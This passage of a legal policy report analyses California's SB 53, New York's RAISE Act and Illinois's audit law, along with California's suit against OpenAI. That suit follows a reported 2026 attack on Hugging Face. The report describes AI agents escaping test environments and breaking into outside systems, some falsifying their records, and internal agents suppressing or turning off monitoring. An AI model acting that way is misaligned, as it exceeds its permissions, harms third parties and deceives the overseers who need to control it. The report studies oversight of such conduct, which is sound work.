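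2. **Harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.** The break-in is the right *kind* of event, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but copying a few files falls far short of $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor could argue that the risk had materialised in part, and that any resulting harm counts. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens.
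3. **Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.** The company probably did lose control of the model, but again nobody was injured.
4. **A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** No injury is necessary. However, the model must have deceived its own developer, for example by falsifying its logs, and breaking into somebody else's servers is not enough by itself.

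The fourth category, on deception, has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception probably would not protect the company in the example, because a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of the people running it. The company could still dispute whether the deception showed a *materially* greater risk of catastrophe.

Whether the company must report therefore depends on whether the model hid what it was doing. A break-in that the model didn't hide would probably go unreported, while one in which it doctored its logs might have to be reported. This is a strange result if the aim is to warn the state about models that escape their tests. The distinction has some practical importance, because METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of their records, and California has since sued OpenAI.

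SB 1047 would have handled the example better. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm, including a model autonomously doing something no user requested. Late amendments to SB 53, by contrast, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The EU's Code of Practice would require a report of a serious break-in even if nobody was hurt.

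The definition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Stolen weights and loss of control count only once someone has been injured, so in those cases the rule doesn't require a warning of "imminent" danger before anyone is hurt.

The company in the example would still have other duties. If it had promised in its framework to keep hacking tests sealed off from the internet and failed to do so, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The company might also mention the episode in its next summary of internal-use risk, perhaps three months later. The victim could report the break-in through the state's public channel, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports.

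From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the definitions of a frontier model and its developers still fit the technology. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Federal rules as a substitute

Developers complain that they may have to report the same event to several governments in different forms. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. The substitute must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require any report to California.

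A developer that tells the office it will use the federal substitute complies with California's reporting rules by following the federal ones. If it fails to follow them, it violates California law. California could therefore enforce federal guidance that no federal agency could enforce, against any developer that had chosen to rely on it.

The clause covers incident reporting only. A developer that used it would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and give the state its summaries of internal-use risk. The clause has also had little to apply to, because the federal government has not replaced even the reporting duties that Trump revoked in January 2025. European rules cannot serve as a substitute, however strict.

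### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe there is a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish or silence them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

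If the dispute reaches court, the employee need only show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. These rules would be a real help to a fired safety researcher. They do not protect outside testers, because the September amendments removed protection for contractors, and they do not cover disclosures to journalists. Other employees who report a violation can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

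Only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty for breaking the rules on frameworks, reports and false statements. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. A California court could add up penalties for several violations, but the law doesn't specify how to count them, for instance whether a missing report is one violation or a new one each day.

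SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the clause provides no fine if they don't.

### Supporters, opponents and voluntary promises

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. AI safety organisations, civil-society groups and labour unions supported it, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and CCIA opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

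OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on neither list. They may not have been neutral, since companies often leave opposition to their trade associations. Still, OpenAI's absence contrasts with its public resistance to SB 1047, and it later called for a stronger law.

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet argued in a joint letter that the law should apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto, and the expert report also cautioned against size-based thresholds. Adopting the groups' proposal would have meant regulating more companies, an unusual request from business groups. Legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law might then be needed.

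The groups also objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and they asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. This worry seems exaggerated, because the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation. Their security objection was stronger, because a state office that collects summaries of how frontier models could cause catastrophes is an attractive target for hackers. The law requires the office to protect the summaries but doesn't specify how.

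Some critics think that SB 53 changes very little because it only turns leading companies' existing voluntary promises into legal duties. Anthropic concedes much of this in its letter of support, writing that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among the others. But it argues that voluntary practices may not last, because competition gives each company a reason to cut back on testing and disclosure as models become more powerful, and that a common legal duty makes cutting back harder.

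The reply is persuasive about disclosure. A company can no longer stop publishing its risk assessments because a rival has stopped, or claim to follow a framework it ignores. The confidential summaries and whistleblower rules also go beyond what most companies had promised. But the critics are largely right about the substance of the promises. If a company's framework committed it to halt training when a model reached a certain level of danger, the company could delete that commitment, publish its reasons within 30 days and still comply.

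## California's first investigations and its suit against OpenAI

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. By early December the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had still not announced a case under the new law. He had sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but under two older and much more general legal rules, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances.

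### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. As a precaution, the company treated it as its first model with "High" cyber capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework promised. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so if the allegation was right, OpenAI had broken the law even if the model harmed no one.

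According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that it complied with the law, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify that wording.

This defence points to a weakness in SB 53, which lets a developer write its own promise and then explain what the wording meant when accused of breaking it. A court could reject the explanation, but only the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty. If OpenAI's clarification narrowed what it had promised, it was arguably a material change to the framework, which the company would have to publish with its reasons within 30 days.

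The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta has announced no action over the model since. His office may be investigating the complaint in private, as prosecutors often do, and it had been preparing for such cases. In late 2025 it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Meanwhile, other developers still have no ruling on how literally they must take their own frameworks.

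### Incident reports in practice

The Hugging Face attack in July was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting rules. Pho (2026) reported for a San Francisco news site, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that state officials had concluded the attack fell below the law's threshold. That conclusion is plausible under the law's wording, since nobody was injured. METR's finding that some agents had falsified records gave the state an argument for the opposite conclusion, though not an easy one to make.

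The law also did not cover break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the law's author, said Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review of the law's definitions excludes the one at issue here, so any update to it would have to come from legislators.

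In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a "surprising 180", and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, likewise describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI had opposed. But Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047. The passage Engadget quotes doesn't mention reporting incidents to the state. If developers had to monitor for incidents but not report them, the state would be as poorly informed as it was in July.

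Nobody appears to have published an incident report filed under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary in 2027. The summary will cover only incidents that meet the legal definition, so it probably won't include the attack on Hugging Face.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in early September. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" and was watching whether AI companies complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. In 2025 he had been one of the officials who approved OpenAI's restructuring, under a binding agreement that required, among other things, an internal committee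 to review the safety and security of each model. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that later in September he said he was also examining Anthropic.

Bonta then served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September and announced it the next day, so some news reports date it to September and others to October (California Attorney General's Office release; Grande, 2026, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). In the release, Bonta said that developers must make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". He thus claimed authority over tests from the outset, while the European Commission has given inconsistent answers about whether the AI Act covers them.

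He filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 and announced it in the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It was the first suit by any state over the cyberattacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The 31-page complaint names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with 100 placeholders for parties the state may identify later. It contains two claims, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out:

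1. **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
2. **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state says that unsafe testing could do more damage to companies, public bodies and ordinary people online than it is worth to society.

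Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI had called it "unprecedented". Bonta's office calls it "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping while it assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled. He also points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

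The state also lists other incidents. In June, a month before the attack, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In early October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

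If OpenAI knew about the June intrusion by July, the intrusion would be strong evidence that the company could foresee the attack. If OpenAI found out only afterwards, the intrusion is better evidence of poor monitoring. The October disclosure supports Bonta's request for a court order because it suggests that the problem continued after the company's first repairs, but it can't show what OpenAI knew in July.

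Bonta describes the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, and IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state says it can't tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow 2026, *California sues OpenAI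 over AI agents hacking a software platform*). These accounts could both be true, since a company can give many briefings and still hand over few documents.

### OpenAI's defence and what the suit could achieve

OpenAI's main public reply is that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It also says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

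OpenAI's complaint about fairness is reasonable, because Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar cases and California has sued none of them. It is weaker as a legal defence, because if every major developer had recognised the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the attack. OpenAI's repairs help it more against the request for a court order, since a judge may see little reason to order what the company has already done.

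Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition, surrender any profits from the misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

The penalties could be very small. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total at $2,500 per violation would be $400,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled, but the state would have to persuade the court to count that way.

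The suit could have other, more important results. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards. He also said the suit could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. A settlement could end discovery early. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

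### Why Bonta used older law

Accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta may still be able to use the statute indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice. His two main legal theories do not depend on SB 53.

The text of SB 53 suggests why Bonta sued under an older law instead. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to risk and follow its own framework, but not to keep its test environment secure. He couldn't use the reporting rules because the state had already concluded that the attack fell below the threshold. The ban on misleading statements comes closest to what he alleges, but he would have to connect OpenAI's assurances about its tests to catastrophic risk or to the company's framework. Under the older law, he can argue more simply that OpenAI misled people about safety.

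The remedies also differ. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the figure in the complaint, but its penalty clause provides only for fines. A prosecutor who mainly wants to change how a company tests its models has good reason to prefer a law that lets a court order the change.

Some people consider SB 53's narrowness a strength. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for dealing with demonstrated risks and expects its reporting rules to give policymakers the information they need to write better rules. Defenders of this view could correctly add that California didn't need a broader statute to sue OpenAI. The older laws also have the advantage of applying to any business, regardless of its revenue or how much computing it used to train a model.

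But general law is a clumsy substitute for safety rules. It doesn't specify in advance how a developer should seal off a test or when to report an escape, and a court may take years to decide whether one company's precautions were good enough. The nuisance claim is especially uncertain because the attack mainly affected one company and much of the public harm Bonta describes is possible future harm.

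SB 53 has also been a poor source of information so far. The public learned of the more than 80 losses of control through the attorney general's case, and he opened his investigation only after an attack that made news worldwide. If the agents had been caught earlier, the state might never have investigated. The EU, which does require reports of serious incidents, has not done much better. Ten days before Bonta sued, its AI Office was still asking OpenAI how many incidents there had been.

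### Florida and other states

Florida sued OpenAI before California did. In June 2026, its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and Sam Altman, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. He also relied on general law. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

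That suit was about harm to ChatGPT's users. By early October, Uthmeier had also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing to develop frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. This request is more drastic than Bonta's and conflicts with Trump's preference for letting the companies police themselves.

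Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, also a Republican, joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI about the July attack, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. A group of 42 attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI in June about matters such as its treatment of minors and its handling of health data, Lyn (2026) reported in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*.

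Most of this activity concerns what chatbots do to the people who use them, so it provides little evidence about support for rules on catastrophic risk. Uthmeier's request for an injunction is an exception, because he is asking a judge for outside oversight of frontier development. California's Democratic legislature had removed independent audits from SB 53 a year earlier.

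## New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53, the New York legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire outside auditors every year. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped both requirements and mostly matches SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it creates an office that can write new rules without going back to the legislature. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

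### The texts of December and March

Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, as Alston & Bird noted. She signed the text that legislators had passed in June. In exchange, they promised to amend it in the new year, an arrangement New York calls a chapter amendment.

The arrangement explains why some reports from that winter contradicted each other. A law firm's summary on Mondaq noted that the signed text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul's press release gave $1 million and $3 million because it described a version of the law that had not yet been enacted.

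*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Cooley, covers most of the changes.

| | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Final law, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
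| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, plus a warning within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
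| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | None specific to AI |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Agency in charge | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one to give it similar abilities cheaply. The December text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). If a company distilled a frontier model for $10 million, using far fewer than 10^26 operations, the final law probably would not cover the result, however capable it was.

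The final law also weakened the requirements for safety plans, though this change is less conspicuous. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the December text required a developer to state its own requirements specifically enough for others to readily determine whether it had followed them. The final law instead requires developers to describe their approach "in detail". In California, OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that its framework was ambiguous. Under New York's December text, that ambiguity could itself have been a violation.

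### What became of the release ban

The December text prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The March amendment deleted this ban, which was similar to one in California's vetoed SB 1047. A developer's framework must still describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. If the review is unfavourable, the company can summarise the results in its transparency report and still release the model, unless its own framework forbids it.

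Hochul gave her reasons in a memo when she signed the bill, writing that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). This is a fair criticism of the ban, because a developer would have had to guess which risks a court would later call unreasonable. But courts routinely judge whether people took unreasonable risks in negligence cases, and instead of removing the ban, legislators could have made it more specific by listing the tests a model had to pass.

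Under the literal text of the law, the ban may have been in force for about a week. The December text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or around 19 March 2026, but Hochul did not sign the amendment moving that date to 2027 until 27 March. The gap apparently had no practical effect. The law firm A&O Shearman had been giving January 2027 as the starting date since early January 2026.

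### Lobbying and the campaign against Alex Bores

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Its co-sponsors included a Republican, Senator Tony Palumbo (BillTrack50, 2025). After the bill passed, technology companies lobbied against it and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*).

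The sponsors accepted this. Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the amendment on 8 January, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The second chamber passed it on 11 March. *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI* quotes Bores at the December signing calling the law "a major victory in what will soon be a national fight".

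Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan when, in November 2025, a political fund called Leading the Future named him as the first candidate it would try to defeat. The fund, whose backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, objected to his work on the RAISE Act. A campaign like this can discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, even if its first target wins. But it does not explain the amendments well, because Hochul was seeking changes before the fund's campaign began, and she signed the final text three months before the Democratic primary in June 2026.

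### How the final law differs from California's

A developer that complies with California's SB 53 has already done most of what New York requires. Cooley found that New York legislators copied California's definition of catastrophic risk and its requirements for what a safety framework must contain. The two states also define a critical safety incident the same way. Their laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report such an incident, what developers must disclose about themselves, and who pays for supervision.

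**Incident reports.** New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by prolonging its investigation. New York also has California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but a warning under that rule does not replace the report to the state, as the law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

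A shorter reporting deadline helps only if the law requires the incident to be reported. Under the shared definition of an incident, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably go unreported in New York too.

**Registration and ownership.** A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it at least every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, so a developer that went public would usually have nobody to name.

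The law gives the office no grounds to reject a developer that files a complete statement and pays its fee, so the filing requirement is not a true licence, though it resembles one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to file. But Wiley reads the law as also allowing the attorney general to seek the much larger general penalty for a missing statement.

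Large developers pay a fee to share the cost of the office that supervises them. The law requires "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify whether that means equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue. The fee gives New York's office a steadier source of money than the EU's AI Office, which depends on the EU budget.

The RAISE Act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's is $1 million for every violation. For ten violations, a company could owe up to $28 million in New York and $10 million in California. Under New York's December text, it could have owed up to $280 million. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers.

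New York's law is weaker than California's in two respects. It has no whistleblower section, so a safety researcher who is fired for reporting a danger has to rely on general employment law. It also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", according to the final text published by the New York State Senate. That includes any chatbot New Yorkers can use, but perhaps not a research model that a company trains and runs entirely in California. Internal models of this kind had the largest role in the Hugging Face attack.

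### Why the power to make rules matters

Legislators had the final text of the RAISE Act ready in January 2026. The law still had not taken effect when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April or when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Any statute on frontier models is likely to face this delay, because a legislature needs months to pass it and companies need more months to prepare.

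DWT notes that California's law does not give the agency that oversees it broad rulemaking power. Legislators can correct SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident only by passing a new bill, which companies could lobby against and the governor could veto. An agency with rulemaking power can propose a change, take comments and adopt it without a new bill.

New York's office may adopt the rules it needs to implement the Act. It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would make models safer or developers more transparent. The law's examples include copies of companies' safety frameworks and information about what happened after an incident.

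The office could try to use this power to close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, for example by requiring developers to report every escape from a test environment, even when nobody is hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. The words "additional reporting" support such a rule. A developer could object that the legislature had already defined the reportable incidents and that an agency can't add to them.

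The state would also have difficulty penalizing a large developer for failing to send a report required only by the office's rule. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to report an incident that the Act itself makes reportable, or fails to send a document required "under this article". The state would have to persuade a court that the report was such a document.

The office probably can't raise or lower the threshold of 10^26 operations, because the statute sets that number. A rule that restored the release ban or the audits would also be easy to challenge, since legislators had just deleted both. And a future governor who disliked AI regulation could appoint officials who wrote no rules.

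The Act lets the office share confidential incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies without new rules. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending the reports and summaries to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. California might then learn of an incident from New York almost two weeks before its own reporting deadline.

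DWT expects that the Department of Financial Services may seek a leading role in AI, as it did in cybersecurity, where it has regulated banks and insurers for almost a decade. The department's experience with cyberattack reports is relevant, but its staff will need different expertise to judge whether a company has tested a model properly for biological risk.

### The office so far

The new office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. Hochul announced his appointment as deputy director on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), leaving him a little over three months to prepare.

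DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

The office has also issued guidance on the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer can follow a different schedule if the office agrees. Such guidance explains existing duties without adding to them. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any formal rules by late November.

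Attorney General Letitia James, who can sue developers that break the law, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. She named Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and was still hiring the rest of the staff, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In September her office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, but the portal does not restore the protection against retaliation that legislators removed.

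On the day the portal for developers opened, Hochul launched a centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems independently. More than 80 scientists will contribute and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," Hochul said, as quoted in Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. But according to Engadget, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it can't examine an unreleased model. Hochul's amendment had removed a requirement that developers let an outsider audit their compliance.

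Hochul's position seems to have hardened since she signed the amendment. In September, after the summer's break-ins, she said the state could look into requiring an AI "kill switch" and called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". Requiring one would probably take another statute, because the Act's rulemaking clause mainly covers reporting and disclosure.

### Gutted or made durable

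The deletions support the view that Hochul and the legislature gutted the law. They removed the ban on release, the audits and the whistleblower protections, and cut the penalties by 90%. The remaining provisions mostly repeat what large developers already have to do in California. If SB 53 stays in force, a company that publishes its framework in California can publish nearly the same document in New York.

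Defenders of the compromise can answer that a law can only protect people if it survives. The White House told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. That complaint is less convincing when two of the largest states use the same definitions and thresholds. Shared rules also cost companies less to follow, so they have less reason to spend money trying to get the law repealed.

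This argument is reasonable about companies but weaker about the federal government. DWT thinks that the amended New York law and California's could both be "prime targets" for a federal challenge, despite their similarity. If Congress bars states from regulating frontier models, it can displace a mild law as easily as a strict one. Illinois has since passed a law that combines similar requirements with independent audits, which suggests that New York could have kept its audit requirement and still passed a law.

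"Gutted" is a fair description of what happened to the developers' duties, but the state gained stronger powers of supervision. The December text did not require developers to register or pay a fee, and it left supervision to an emergency-services agency. The final law provides a specialised office, DIGIT, with money to run it and the power to demand information beyond what the law specifies. Those powers could eventually make New York's law stricter than California's, but only if DIGIT hires people who understand frontier models and then writes the rules.

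## Illinois and the second round of state laws

California's legislature removed the requirement for independent audits from SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's did the same with the RAISE Act six months later. On 6 July 2026, however, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California followed in September with two laws that set standards for AI auditors but do not require anyone to use one. State rules therefore became stricter in 2026, although no auditor has to start work until 2028.

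### What Illinois copied and what it added

Most of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, comes from the earlier California and New York laws. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Its whistleblower protections and its rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk are nearly the same as California's. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones match New York's. It bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models themselves, a restriction similar to one in California's law. Illinois also copied the definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably go unreported there too.

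Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) ranks the audit requirement as the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. Illinois also lets developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports, whereas California's version of this clause covers only incident reporting. A federal law without audits could therefore free developers from the Illinois audit only by overriding the state law.

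### The yearly audit

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the Act. That section contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them directly. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company has substantially complied;
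- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and advice on how to do better;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

An early version of the bill did not limit who could serve as an auditor. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job. Legislators then required auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience in employing or contracting experts on the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But Illinois does not license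 auditors or approve a company's choice. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient.

According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, said many people expect developers to hire the four largest accounting firms. He thought developers might also use smaller research organisations such as METR. The accounting firms have many staff who can inspect a company's controls, but fewer who understand how a model might deceive its testers. METR has that expertise but is small.

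The auditor gets unredacted access to all reasonably necessary materials, although the company may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy. A bad report carries no penalty in itself, but the attorney general could use it as evidence that a company had broken its own framework, unless the redactions hid the relevant part. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, gets signatories' safety frameworks unredacted.

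### Why the audits start in 2028

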